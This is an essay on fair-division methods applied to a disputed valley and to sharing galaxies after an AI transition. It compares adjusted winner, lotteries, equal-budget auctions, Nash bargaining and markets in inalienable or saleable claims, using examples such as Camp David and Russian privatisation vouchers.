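If both sides stay, they can try to exploit the fact that they want different things. *Adjusted winner*, a procedure that the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor set out in *Fair Division* (1996), asks two parties to spread 100 points each over the items in dispute. In the valley, the points might look like this:

| Item | Minority | Rest of region |
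|---|---|---|
| Shrine | 40 | 10 |
| Farmland | 25 | 15 |
| Reservoir | 20 | 30 |
| Market town | 10 | 35 |
| Mountain pass | 5 | 10 |

Each item goes first to whichever side gave it more points. The minority gets the shrine and the farmland, worth 65 points to it, and the region gets the rest, worth 75. The region then hands something back, beginning with the item it values least relative to the minority. This is the reservoir, at 30 points to 20. If it gives up a fraction *x*, the totals are equal when

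65 + 20*x* = 75 − 30*x*,

so *x* is one-fifth. Both sides finish with 69 points, compared with 50 if they had cut every item in half.

Brams and Taylor proved that neither side would prefer the other's portion, that both sides value their own portions equally, and that no other division would make one side better off without hurting the other. The two sides never have to split more than one item. But the proof assumes that both sides assign their points honestly and that the value of each item doesn't depend on who gets the others, which might be false for farmland that needs the reservoir's water.

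A side can gain by lying about how much it values each item. If the minority knew the region's points, it could claim to value the shrine at 11, the farmland at 16, the reservoir at 31, the town at 36 and the pass at 6. It would then get the shrine, the farmland and nearly four-fifths of the reservoir, worth 81 points on its true values, and leave the region with 51. A superintelligent AI might detect the lie, or could at least keep each side's points secret from the other.

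Brams and Jeffrey Togman applied the procedure to the 1978 Camp David talks in *Camp David: Was the Agreement Fair?* (1996). They estimated how Egypt and Israel would have allocated their points:

| Issue | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Sinai peninsula | 55 | 35 |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 5 | 10 |
| West Bank and Gaza | 10 | 20 |
| Formal link between the accords | 5 | 10 |
| Palestinian rights | 20 | 5 |
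| Jerusalem | 5 | 20 |

Egypt initially wins on Sinai and Palestinian rights, which gives it 75 points, and Israel wins on everything else, which gives it 60. Egypt must then concede one-sixth of Sinai, which leaves each side with almost 66 points. In the actual settlement, Egypt recovered the whole peninsula but accepted limits on its forces there, which Brams and Togman treat as a comparable concession.

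The match is weak evidence that the procedure would have produced the agreement, because Brams and Togman already knew the outcome when they chose the points. A bigger problem is that Palestinians had no points to allocate, although the talks covered their rights and land they claimed. A division of the valley could likewise be fair between the two governments but ignore a third group living there. Adjusted winner works for only two parties, while auctions with equal budgets can include many.

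### Places that neither side will trade

Suppose that both sides give the shrine 96 points and each of the other four items one. Adjusted winner would give one side the shrine, then have it hand over about 48% of it, leaving both sides with 50 points. They would do no better than if they had split every item in half, and they would have to divide the shrine, the one item neither wanted to divide.

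They could share jurisdiction instead. According to Luoma's (2023) review of *Sharing Territories*, a later work by Nine, Nine would give places that people cannot sensibly split, such as cities and river basins, a common government for local matters, even where they cross a state border. She would also forbid larger units to divide them. Luoma asks why a treaty or a joint commission wouldn't be enough, like the body through which Canada and the United States already cooperate over their shared waters. A commission would probably be enough for the reservoir, but for the shrine the parties might need an authority that neither could overrule, which an enforcing AI could provide.

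Communities could also take turns controlling the same land. France and Spain exchange control of Pheasant Island, in the river between them, every six months, but the island is uninhabited. Residents could hardly live under marriage and property laws that changed twice a year. Places of worship are easier to share this way. After a Jewish settler murdered 29 Muslim worshippers at the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron in 1994, Israel divided the building between Jews and Muslims, but each group has all of it for ten days a year. Such a schedule is easiest when the two groups' most important days differ. The Israeli army enforces the schedule at Hebron, so one party to the wider conflict is also the guard. An impartial AI could avoid this problem.

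None of this helps if a group wants the other side to have no access at all. Offering more money may make matters worse. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that required painful concessions. Among people who treated the disputed issue as sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the deal also required the other side to give up something it held sacred.

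An apology or a renounced claim is therefore a better opening offer than a thousand galaxies. If one side still insists on exclusive possession, no division will be acceptable to both sides. The AI can then impose shared access, leave the shrine with its present holder or draw lots for it.

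## Lots, auctions and bargaining as ways to divide

Communities could divide all of space by drawing lots, holding an auction or bargaining. To compare these procedures, suppose two communities, A and B, have equal claims to the reachable universe. Near space consists of the galaxies from which a signal could get back to Earth, and far space is the rest. Each community divides 100 points between the two regions according to how much it values them. A wants to hear from its settlements, so it gives near space 90 points and far space 10. B cares more about the number of galaxies, so it gives near space 40 and far space 60.

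### Three tests of a division

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois set out the standard tests. A division among *n* parties is *proportional* if each gets at least 1/*n* of the total value by its own measure, here 50 points. It is *envy-free* if no party prefers another's share to its own. It is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no party could gain without another losing.

If A and B each took half of each region, both would have 50 points and neither would envy the other. But the division would not be efficient, because if A swapped its half of far space for B's half of near space, A would have 90 points and B would have 60. Giving everything to A would be efficient, because any change would leave A with less, but it would fail the other two tests.

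With two communities, a proportional division is also envy-free, because a community that values its own share at half the total or more must value the other's at half or less. With three, a community could value its own share at a third of the total and still envy a neighbour whose share it values at half.

None of these tests compares one community's points with another's. A community's points only measure its share against what else it could have had, so A's 90 points and B's 60 don't show that A is better off. The enforcing AI therefore doesn't have to judge whether a monk with one star is happier than a sculptor with a thousand galaxies.

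### Equal chances instead of equal shares

The Baseline Scenario's *Allocative Efficiency for Beginners* (2011) describes a problem that the economist Allen Sanderson sets his new students at the University of Chicago. Forty more people want to take the course, and he has room for ten. The students suggest seniority, grades, a queue outside his office at 8 am or a random draw, and someone always suggests an auction. The draw would give each person the same one-in-four chance, but the shares would be unequal because thirty people would get nothing. That is reasonable for a place on a course, since a quarter of a place is useless. A lottery for sunlight or galaxies needs a better justification, because people can split those.

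A coin toss could decide whether A or B got near space, with the other taking far space. Half the time they would end up with 90 and 60 points, and half the time they would get 10 and 40 and both want to swap. Each would average 50 points, the same as if they split both regions in half. If the winner of the toss chose a region instead, the result would always be 90 and 60, but only because A and B prefer different regions.

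The number of draws also matters. If the AI gave each of the 20 billion galaxies to a person picked at random from 8.2 billion, the average would be 2.4 galaxies per person, but about 9% of people (more than 700 million) would get none. Luck would make much less difference to groups. The monastery of 1,000 could expect about 2,440 galaxies and would almost always get within 150 of that number. A separate draw for each galaxy would give communities nearly equal shares per head, and their members could even out the remaining differences among themselves.

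A single draw for everything is far riskier. If two parties each start with 0.5 units and draw lots for the whole of a thousandfold expansion, a party with linear values would like the draw as much as an even split. A party with logarithmic utility would value the draw only as much as a guaranteed 45-fold increase in its holdings, although an even split would multiply them by a thousand. One with the strongly satiable utility used earlier would value it no more than a guaranteed doubling. Communities that want comfort would therefore have the best reason to object, while those that want to fill the universe would not mind. Later generations in the losing community might also resent being poor because of a draw held before they were born.

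To run a lottery, the AI needs to know only who the claimants are and what they can win. Claimants can't gain by misreporting their preferences, because the draw doesn't use them. But they would have to trust the draw, which is difficult if a superintelligence controls it and may be able to predict or steer the result. One remedy is for every community to submit a random number in secret and let the sum pick the winner. As long as the numbers stay secret, the result is unpredictable if at least one community is honest.

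The Space Review's *Races, beauty contests, franchises, and build-out requirements for lunar property* (2004), by the chief economist of an auction firm, opposes lotteries for land on the Moon. Lotteries hand out property quickly, but not necessarily to the people who want it most or will develop it. In the United States, winners of lotteries for radio spectrum resold their licences for hundreds of millions of dollars, and the outcry over "unjust enrichment" ended the practice. The article objects more strongly to hearings, in which applicants compete to show that they deserve the property, because hearings waste millions on studies and invite fraud. An enforcing AI that held hearings would also have to judge whose way of life deserved the galaxies, which it is supposed to avoid.

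### Dworkin's island

Dworkin's argument for equal resources uses an auction. In his story, shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources and want to divide them fairly. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) quotes the test they adopt, under which a division is not equal if anyone would prefer someone else's bundle.

Dworkin thought the envy test was too weak by itself. Whoever made the division could trade everything on the island for claret and plovers' eggs and give everyone the same amount. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but a survivor who hated claret and plovers' eggs would have good reason to complain.

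The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes how Dworkin's auction works. Every survivor starts with the same number of tokens (he uses clamshells). An auctioneer sorts the resources into lots and suggests a price for each. The survivors say what they would buy at those prices. If any lot has no buyer or more than one, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again, until each lot has exactly one buyer.

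A and B each have 100 tokens to spend on parts of a region. The auctioneer starts by pricing near space at 120 tokens and far space at 80. At those prices, A wants only near space but can afford just five-sixths of it, while B wants only far space and could buy 1.25 times as much as there is. So the auctioneer lowers the price of near space and raises the price of far space until both cost 100. A then buys the near space, worth 90 points to it, and B buys the far space, worth 60 points to it. This division passes all three tests.

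The price of a share reflects what other people give up when they don't get it. In *Dworkin's Auction* (2019), a set of class notes from Pomona College, a tiny apartment in Manhattan could count as equal to a large ranch in Wyoming because so many people want to live in Manhattan. Similarly, one nearby galaxy might count as equal to a thousand at the edge of the reachable universe. Galaxies make a poor unit for shares, but the auction avoids this problem because the bidders decide how much size and distance matter.

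Dworkin's island has no inhabitants, which makes it a much better model for space than for Earth. On Earth, people who already lived in a valley would have to outbid everyone else for their own homes, and might spend all their tokens to stay. Dworkin saw a similar problem with talent. Brown describes Adrian, a gifted farmer who would rather write indifferent poetry. If others could bid for his labour, he would have to spend most of his clamshells buying it back. Dworkin called this "the slavery of the talented" and kept people's abilities out of the auction. By the same reasoning, an auction of space should leave out inhabited land and people's labour, including the labour of digital minds.

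An equal division would not stay equal for long. One owner's probes might fail, or a galaxy might turn out to be inhabited. Dworkin would let people buy insurance, so that anyone who declines it has chosen to gamble. Nobody can insure in advance against some misfortunes, such as being born blind. For these, he would work out what cover the average person would have bought, then tax everyone to pay for it. People born after the division would need something similar, because they had no tokens to spend.

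### What equal budgets guarantee

Economists call this kind of division a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen trace it to Duncan Foley (1967) and Hal Varian (1974). An *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian says that Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on their idea of envy-free allocation.

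Nobody envies anybody because all the budgets are equal. A could have afforded whatever B bought, and chose something else.

The University of Illinois' *Fair Division through Competitive Equilibrium* gives a proof by contradiction that the auction's division is efficient. The proof assumes that another division would make one community better off and none worse off. At the auction's prices, that community's new share must cost more than its budget, or it would have bought that share already. Every other community's new share must cost at least its budget, or it could have afforded something better. Together, the new shares would then cost more than all the budgets combined. But the budgets add up to the price of the whole stock, so no such division can exist.

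Efficiency doesn't depend on the budgets being equal, and there can be good reasons to vary them. Babaioff and colleagues begin with the example of two food banks that must divide a donation but serve populations of different sizes. Similarly, a rule of 100 tokens per person would give the monastery 100,000 tokens and the federation 100 billion. Communities that use an auction must therefore still agree on a division rule to set how many tokens each gets.

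An auction with equal budgets also cannot settle a dispute over a single indivisible thing, as Segal-Halevi points out in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes*. If two communities with 100 tokens each want the same shrine and nothing else, both will want to buy it at any price up to 100, and neither can afford it above that. Babaioff and colleagues avoid this problem by considering unequal budgets. A community with 101 tokens could outbid the other, but if a coin toss decided who got the extra token, the auction would just be a lottery.

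In other cases, several sets of prices work. The notes from Pomona College describe Bob and John, who share six baskets of eggs and six bottles of wine. Bob could end up with four baskets and one bottle, or with four baskets and two bottles, and neither he nor John would want to swap bundles in either case. The envy test gives an AI no reason to choose one result over the other, but Bob would care which it chose.

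*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) finds that this ambiguity disappears for goods whose values add up, as in the example of A and B, but is common when people divide burdens. If communities used equal budgets to share out pollution or the cost of guarding borders, there could be many possible divisions, with very different consequences for each community.

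Adjusted winner, the points procedure for two parties, would instead make A hand over 23% of near space, so that both finished with 69 points. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) defends equal budgets against rules that equalise satisfaction. One of its arguments is that a party's bid for something it never gets shouldn't affect the division. If A pretended to value far space at 25 points instead of 10, and near space at 75, adjusted winner would let it keep 87% of near space instead of 77%, even though A gets no far space either way. The same false bid would not change the auction's result.

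### False bids

Bigger lies can also benefit the liar in the auction. If B claimed to value near space at 89 and far space at 11, near space would cost 178 tokens and far space 22. B could buy all of far space and spend its remaining 78 tokens on 44% of near space. By its true values, B would have 77.5 points instead of 60, and A would drop from 90 to about 51.

A could try the opposite trick and claim to value near space at 41 and far space at 59, but it would gain only about 1.5 points because it wants little in far space. If both told these lies at once, A would get far space, worth 10 points to A, and B would get near space, worth 40 points to B. Both would be worse off than if they had halved each region.

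Redesigning the procedure probably won't remove the problem entirely. Branzei proves in a doctoral thesis on fair division an impossibility theorem for truthful procedures in the standard model of cake-cutting, where a referee divides a cake by asking people how they value its pieces. The theorem resembles a famous result about voting, which implies that almost any election with three or more candidates can give someone a reason to vote insincerely.

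Lying is much less likely to help a bidder when there are many others. If a hundred communities shared A's wishes and a hundred shared B's, one community of B's type could hardly move the prices. If it told the lie that earned B 17.5 extra points, it would get near space worth about 40 points instead of far space worth 60. A federation of a billion people bidding as one could still move prices, so it would be safer for individuals to bid separately.

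Even honest bidders may not know what to bid. Students in another class at Pomona College objected that hardly anyone knows all their life ambitions at a single moment. Someone bidding for a distant galaxy would have to guess what their descendants will want there billions of years from now.

A superintelligent AI could give advice, or it could ignore the bids and estimate each community's wishes from the way it lives. Estimating would make lying harder, but the AI would need to observe each community closely, and a community that disagreed with its estimate would have no say in the division.

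### When some bidders have more to spend

Suppose the communities bid with money, and B has 5,000 tokens to A's 100, the same ratio as between the wealth of a city resident and that of a federation citizen. Near space then costs 2,040 tokens and far space 3,060. B buys all of far space and 95% of near space and gets 98 points, while A gets 4.4. The result is still efficient, but A envies B and gets less than a tenth of what it would get if each region were split in half.

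The Space Review favours auctions because they guarantee that property goes to whoever values it most, which is true only if value means willingness to pay. A gave near space 90 of its 100 points and still lost nearly all of it, because B had more to spend. In the article's example, a transport company makes an all-or-nothing bid for the entire Moon and wins if its offer exceeds the sum of all the other best bids. If many bidders had equal tokens, no single company could do this.

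The article suggests that auctions might be the best policy even if the organisers burned the proceeds. But the proceeds matter a great deal to people who can't afford to buy anything, because an equal payment to everyone would compensate them for the galaxies that the rich had bought, much as Steiner's global fund would.

Mises Wire notes that Dworkin shared the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises's picture of consumers voting with their dollars, but thought the votes were fair only if everyone started with equal resources. The *AI 2040* scenario also uses an auction, to allocate galaxies, though the type of auction probably matters less than what the bidders pay with. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved the question of which type to use out of the main text, in case it put off policymakers in Washington.

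### Nash's solution

Powerful groups may refuse to give up their advantages for a handful of tokens and insist on negotiating instead. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal that two rational parties should reach. If *u*A is the utility that A gets from a deal and *d*A is its utility at the disagreement point, with the same notation for B, the Nash solution is the deal that maximises

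(*u*A − *d*A) × (*u*B − *d*B).

Multiplying the parties' gains instead of adding them prevents a party from getting more by inflating all its numbers. In an example from the University of Illinois, one party values three goods at 3, 2 and 2, and another values them at 20, 20 and 30. Giving everything to the second party produces the highest total, but the product is highest when the first party gets all of the first good and half of the second. The first party then has 4 of its 7 points, and the second has 40 of its 70.

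Now let A and B divide one unit that both value linearly. If the talks fail, A will get 0.4 and B will get 0.1, and conflict will destroy the rest. A deal that gives A a share of *x* has a product of

(*x* − 0.4) × (0.9 − *x*),

which is highest halfway between 0.4 and 0.9. A therefore gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. In effect, each takes what it would have had without a deal, and they split the remaining 0.5 equally. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) gives a more general formula in which they can split the remainder in other proportions. If A took three-fifths of it, for instance, A would end up with 0.7.

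A has the same advantage under the main rival to Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* sets out both. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here each could gain at most 0.5, so each gains half of that, and the shares are again 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The division is efficient but neither proportional nor envy-free, because B has less than half.

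Bargaining is closely related to the auction. Bogomolnaia and colleagues explain that when goods have additive values, the equal-budget division maximises the product of the parties' utilities. For A and B that product is 90 × 60, or 5,400, compared with 2,500 if they halve each region. This division is also the Nash solution for two parties that would both get nothing without a deal. For goods with additive values, an equal-budget auction and Nash bargaining therefore differ only in the disagreement point.

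An AI applying Nash's formula would have to know what each party could get without a deal and how much it values every possible share. A community could gain by lying about either, exaggerating its strength or pretending to be greedier than it is. Suppose that both parties get nothing if talks fail, that A has linear values, and that B's utility is the square root of its share, so that half of the stock is worth 71% as much to B as all of it. The Nash solution gives A two-thirds and B one-third. If B convinced the AI that its values were linear too, it would get half. Communities with satiable values would therefore have to hide how little would satisfy them to avoid getting a smaller share.

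### Threats before the talks

When the two parties divide one unit that they value linearly, A's share is

0.5 + (*d*A − *d*B) ÷ 2.

A gains as much from lowering B's disagreement point by 0.1 as from raising its own by 0.1, so weapons that could only do harm would be worth buying. For example, A might spend 0.02 on weapons that would destroy B's 0.1 if the talks failed. A's share would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, a net gain of 0.03, without the weapons ever being used. If B then spent 0.02 on weapons that would destroy 0.1 of A's holdings, the shares would return to 0.65 and 0.35, but each would be 0.02 poorer than before the arms race.

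In 1953 Nash added threats to his model, with each party choosing before the bargaining began what it would do if the talks failed. The following year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite became the first professional philosopher to use game theory formally on a problem of ethics, in a lecture that drew on Nash's bargaining problem. Braithwaite imagined two musicians in neighbouring flats, Luke on piano and Matthew on trumpet, who would each like to play undisturbed. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should have 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less, and the American philosopher John Rawls objected that dividing things by the power to threaten is not a conception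 of justice.

Superintelligent negotiators might not remove this advantage. In *AI 2040*, countries may give their AIs their own values and let them settle conflicts by what Astral Codex Ten calls "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Such AIs might avoid the arms race by predicting who would win it, but they could then agree on the same unequal shares, and no human could check how much the threats had influenced the result. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario's supplement on space warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete to strengthen their positions beforehand.

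Abundance weakens threats if the communities need a deal to expand. If the stock grew to 1,000 units but A and B would still get only 0.4 and 0.1 units without a deal, bargaining would give A 500.15 units and B 499.85. But if failed talks led to a race that gave A 40% of the galaxies and B 10%, the amount each would get without a deal would grow with the stock, and A would still end up with 65% however many galaxies there were.

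### Whether an enforcing AI could set a neutral disagreement point

An enforcing AI could make threats useless by itself deciding what happens if talks fail. If it banned launches until there was a deal, failure would leave everyone without galaxies. It could instead divide each region equally unless the communities agreed on something better. The table shows how much this choice matters for A and B when they divide near and far space.

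| If the talks fail | A's points under the Nash solution | B's points under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 90 | 60 |
| Each side gets half of each region (50 points each) | 81 | 64 |
| A race leaves A with 10 points and B with 80 | 28 | 88 |

Both of the AI's options protect A from B's greater strength, but they produce different results. When B is already sure of half of each region, it has less to gain from a deal and can hold out for more. Even a ban on launches may favour one side, since a patient community can wait longer than one eager to settle space.

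Equal shares seem the better disagreement point, since any community could then refuse a deal that left it with less than its proportional share. Fisher and McClennen find a similar idea in Rawls, who thought that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. They argue that bargaining could lead to Rawls's principle only if the bargaining did not depend on threats. But someone who thinks that wealth or early work on space probes deserves a larger share will not accept equality as neutral, so choosing the disagreement point reopens the argument about division rules.

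The enforcing AI must also exist before it can protect anyone, and the strongest parties may be able to stop others from creating it. In the case with disagreement points of 0.4 and 0.1, an AI that divided the unit equally would give A 0.5. That is less than the 0.65 A could get by bargaining but more than the 0.4 it would have without a deal, so A could gain from accepting such an AI if the alternative was conflict. If A expected 0.7 from a conflict, it would lose by accepting an equal division, and the others would have to offer it more than 0.7 for it to agree.

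## Selling, trading and pooling shares

However the communities divide resources, the division lasts only as long as they keep their shares. Allowing people to sell could make shares that started equal as unequal as shares set by wealth, but banning sales would force a family that wants to live quietly on Earth to keep galaxies it has no use for. Owners might also gain by pooling their shares for purposes many of them support.

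### Claims for everyone, and a market in them

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed published plan for handing out space, in its epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

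In the epilogue, everyone receives claims to resources in space and may sell them for assets on Earth. Rules against slavery and torture bind every owner. The supplement raises the possibility of releasing the resources in stages and of imposing a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes even the waiting period as somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests sending a guardian AI with every probe so that no colony can seize what belongs to others, a suggestion that Forethought quotes. One of the scenario's authors wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that these details are a sketch of what a solution might look like, and that in practice he would mostly leave such questions to AIs that were good enough at philosophy to answer them.

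The sellers would be rich by present standards, so nobody would have to sell a galaxy to buy food. In this world, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, but a "citizen's dividend" supports everyone. Astral Codex Ten reports that it rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The epilogue also includes the idea of giving 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. If 1% of today's population qualified, each of them would get about 24 galaxies on top of the 2.2 that everyone would get from the other 90%. A prize that large would attract people skilled mainly at appearing altruistic. Critics also doubt that the prize would change much behaviour before the division, because someone who fears being poor forever is more likely to accumulate wealth than to do good and hope for a reward.

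### What each side gains from a sale

Sales would let individuals swap near space for far space, as communities A and B could. Suppose one person wants only near galaxies, and another wants as many galaxies as possible, near or far. An equal share gives each about 0.24 near galaxies and 2.2 far ones. If the second person trades their whole near share for half of the first person's far galaxies, the first person doubles their near space, and the second person's total rises from 2.4 galaxies to 3.3, a gain of 35%.

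Many people would prefer something closer to home, such as a house by the sea, while a buyer with linear values might gladly give up land on Earth for a few more galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that people with satiable values will trade most of their resources to people with linear values. One reason is the risk that a distant galaxy will turn out to be occupied already. Someone who wants a comfortable life has little reason to exchange a certain holding near Earth for an uncertain one far away, but someone with linear values will take the gamble if the expected number of galaxies is higher.

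Trade could also make a division safer. A party with linear values that holds half of a vastly expanded stock should try to seize 90% of it if the chance of failure is below about 44%. If it can instead reach 80% by buying from contented neighbours, at a price it considers small, the same attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 11%. Communities that care little for distant space might therefore want a market for their own protection as well as for the payment.

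### The price of a galaxy

One estimate from 2026, offered as a weakly held best guess, is that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market now.

The upper figure of $25,000 per galaxy comes from assuming that buyers would value all 20 billion galaxies together as highly as everything people own today, about $500 trillion. Counting only the $260 trillion of assets that people can readily invest gives $13,000. These prices are fractions of the world's wealth, so a person with average wealth, about $60,000, could buy 2.4 galaxies at the higher price, which is an equal share. *If the stars were given out today* implies almost the same price, since its 4.4 million stars per dollar come to about $23,000 for a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

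The price could exceed $25,000. If people came to care much more about space than about anything on Earth, they might value the galaxies at nine times all other assets, which would raise the price to $225,000.

The lower figure of $250 per galaxy, or about 1% of the world's assets for all of them, is based on a guess about politics. If the galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would see that a few people had bought the universe for almost nothing, and might cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. At $250 each, all 20 billion galaxies would cost $5 trillion, less than a third of what billionaires own today, but those billionaires could afford only about 3% of the galaxies at $25,000 each.

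The threat of cancelling unfair sales can't serve as a price floor, because it pushes the price down. A buyer who would pay $2,500 for a secure title should pay only $250 for one that has a 90% chance of being cancelled. The lower price makes the sale look more unfair, which makes cancellation more likely and pushes the price down further. An enforcing AI that guaranteed every title would prevent this, but it would also make unfair sales permanent.

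Distance also matters to some buyers. Others would pay as much for a galaxy 10 billion light years away as for one 5 million light years away, while people living traditional lives on Earth might pay almost nothing for either. If buyers wanted only the 2 billion galaxies that could exchange messages with Earth, and spent the same total on them, the price of each would rise to between $2,500 and $250,000, and the other 18 billion would be nearly worthless. It is unclear how much messages would matter to someone filling galaxies with happy lives. One suggestion is that finding the best design for such lives might take a tenth of the universe's computing power, so settlers would need to share results. A sceptic replied that no physical design is likely to need so much searching.

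The estimate's most questionable assumption is that ordinary savings keep their share of the world's wealth. In *AI 2040*, average real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If someone's $60,000 grew only 20-fold in that time, it would buy 0.24 galaxies at the top price instead of 2.4. Over longer periods, new shares dilute old ones, managers take a cut, and revolutions wipe out owners. Investors might also lose their bargaining power. They earn returns now because production needs their factories and machines, but a machine that could build almost anything from raw matter would need very little from them. However, early holdings might keep their value because whoever controlled most of the solar system's matter and energy could turn it into military power.

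Even if the estimate is right, galaxies may be a poor purchase for altruists. A millionth of the reachable universe, or 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5 million and $500 million. According to one reply, the cost would be about $20 million, and some donations available today would do a hundred times as much good as buying the galaxies.

### Too many sellers for the money

The estimate concerns an auction. If everyone received a claim for free, billions of people could try to sell at once. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of them, even if most cared only a little about their part of the universe. Some would also keep their claims for more unusual reasons, such as hoping that new forms of life would worship them.

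Suppose today's billionaires spent a tenth of their wealth, $1.6 trillion, on buying people's claims, each covering 2.4 galaxies. If people held out for $25,000 a galaxy, or about $61,000 a claim, the billionaires could buy only 26 million claims, 0.3% of the total. But if half of humanity were willing to sell at any price, each seller would get about $390. A shortage of money can therefore lead to few sales or very low prices, depending on the lowest price owners will accept.

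Growth does not clearly change this. After a 200-fold expansion, the buyers would have 200 times as much to spend, but a person with an income of $1.6 million a year would also want far more than $61,000. The outcome depends on how the buyers' wealth compares with the sellers' asking price.

The shortage would also ease with time, because buyers could buy claims gradually. If billionaires spent only the $800 billion a year that their wealth could earn, at $61,000 a claim, they would buy 13 million claims a year and all 8.2 billion in a little over 600 years. Owners who lived for millions of years would have a long time to change their minds about selling, and one careless or desperate decision would be enough to lose a claim. The number of claims might therefore delay concentration for centuries, but it would not reliably prevent it.

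### Shares that nobody may sell

Opponents of the epilogue's market object that it leaves the wealthy with most of the universe, which they think a different rule could prevent. The lifespan objection raises the stakes beyond luxury. Rich countries have mostly ended famine and plague, yet people in them still die of poverty when they can't get medicine or a home, and something similar could happen among people who each own a galaxy. The critics also worry that people in political debate could easily shorten "a permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone in it is rich" to "a permanent underclass is acceptable."

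The critics propose making shares *inalienable*, which means that owners cannot give them up. Owners could not sell a share, use it as security for a loan, or disguise a sale as something like a thousand-year lease. The law already restricts some transfers in this way. Most countries ban the sale of organs, Americans can't sign away their future Social Security payments, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. The critics think a share that determines how long its owner will live is more like these cases than like a house or a car.

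Another reason for a ban is to protect descendants. If shares pass down family lines, as they would under a fixed census, a parent who sells disinherits all their descendants. In a community that doubled every 30 years, one person's sale could leave 1,024 people without a share after three centuries, and none of them would have agreed to it. The same could happen to a whole community if it held its galaxies jointly and a majority voted to sell.

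The most obvious drawback of a ban is that it prevents trades. The critics answer that hardly any resources would go unused, because even owners with no interest in space could mine their share and send the output home. This would work for nearby stars, but nothing can return from nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies. An owner who cared only about life at home could benefit from those galaxies only by selling them.

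A ban could therefore be limited to the resources people need for a long life, where the critics' argument is strongest. Dividing the Milky Way alone would give everyone about a dozen stars. If nobody could sell those stars but everyone could sell their shares of other galaxies, even the most careless seller would keep enough energy to run a human brain for an almost unimaginably long time. This would address the worry about destitution but not the one about inequality, because the wealthy could still live much longer by buying galaxies.

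Disguised sales would be harder to stop. An owner could keep the title to a galaxy but promise to use it exactly as someone else wished, in return for a villa. The enforcing AI would have to distinguish this from a gift, a marriage settlement or a sincere change of heart. A strict ban would also rule out agreements many people would want to allow, such as a promise between two communities to respect each other's values when they build.

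A waiting period is a milder restriction, but it might be extended, as happened in Alaska. Under a 1971 law, the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations that they owned. Shareholders could not sell their stock for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, and in 1987 Congress extended the restriction indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The delay gave people time to see what they could lose. Requiring a vote protected reluctant members from being bought out one at a time, but it also stopped others from leaving with their money.

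### The Russian vouchers

Critics compare the epilogue's market to the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s. They say ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and that within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

From October 1992, the Russian government offered every citizen, about 148 million people, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles that could be exchanged for shares. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, many families needed cash, and few people could judge what a factory was worth. Many people sold their vouchers, for roughly $5 to $20 each. Even at $20, all the vouchers together would have cost only about $3 billion. Other people put theirs into the companies they worked for or into hundreds of investment funds, many of which collapsed or never paid anything.

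But the sale of vouchers was only one cause of the concentration that followed. In most large privatised companies, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares on favourable terms, so outsiders with vouchers competed for the rest. Managers then often gained control of the workers' shares.

Some of the most famous fortunes came from a later scheme, in 1995, when the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its shares in major companies as security. When it didn't repay, the lenders could sell the shares, and they mostly sold them to themselves or their allies. The auctions brought in about $170 million for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, $159 million for 45% of the oil company Yukos and $100 million for 51% of another, Sibneft. Citizens had never held these shares, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the deals.

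People in *AI 2040* would be under much less pressure to sell than Russians were in 1992, because they would have large incomes and honest AI advisers could tell them what their claims were worth. Having so many sellers could still push prices down. The 1995 auctions also suggest that if a plan keeps some galaxies in reserve, whoever manages the reserve could pass them to insiders without buying any claims from the public.

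### Trading values instead of galaxies

Owners can also keep their shares and gain by changing how they use them. In a *moral trade*, people with different values each do something that furthers the other's values. Forethought describes two people who own a galaxy each. One wants as much pleasure as possible and the other wants freedom. The first could make the inhabitants of one galaxy much freer while reducing their pleasure only slightly. In return, the second could make the inhabitants of the other galaxy happier while reducing their freedom only slightly.

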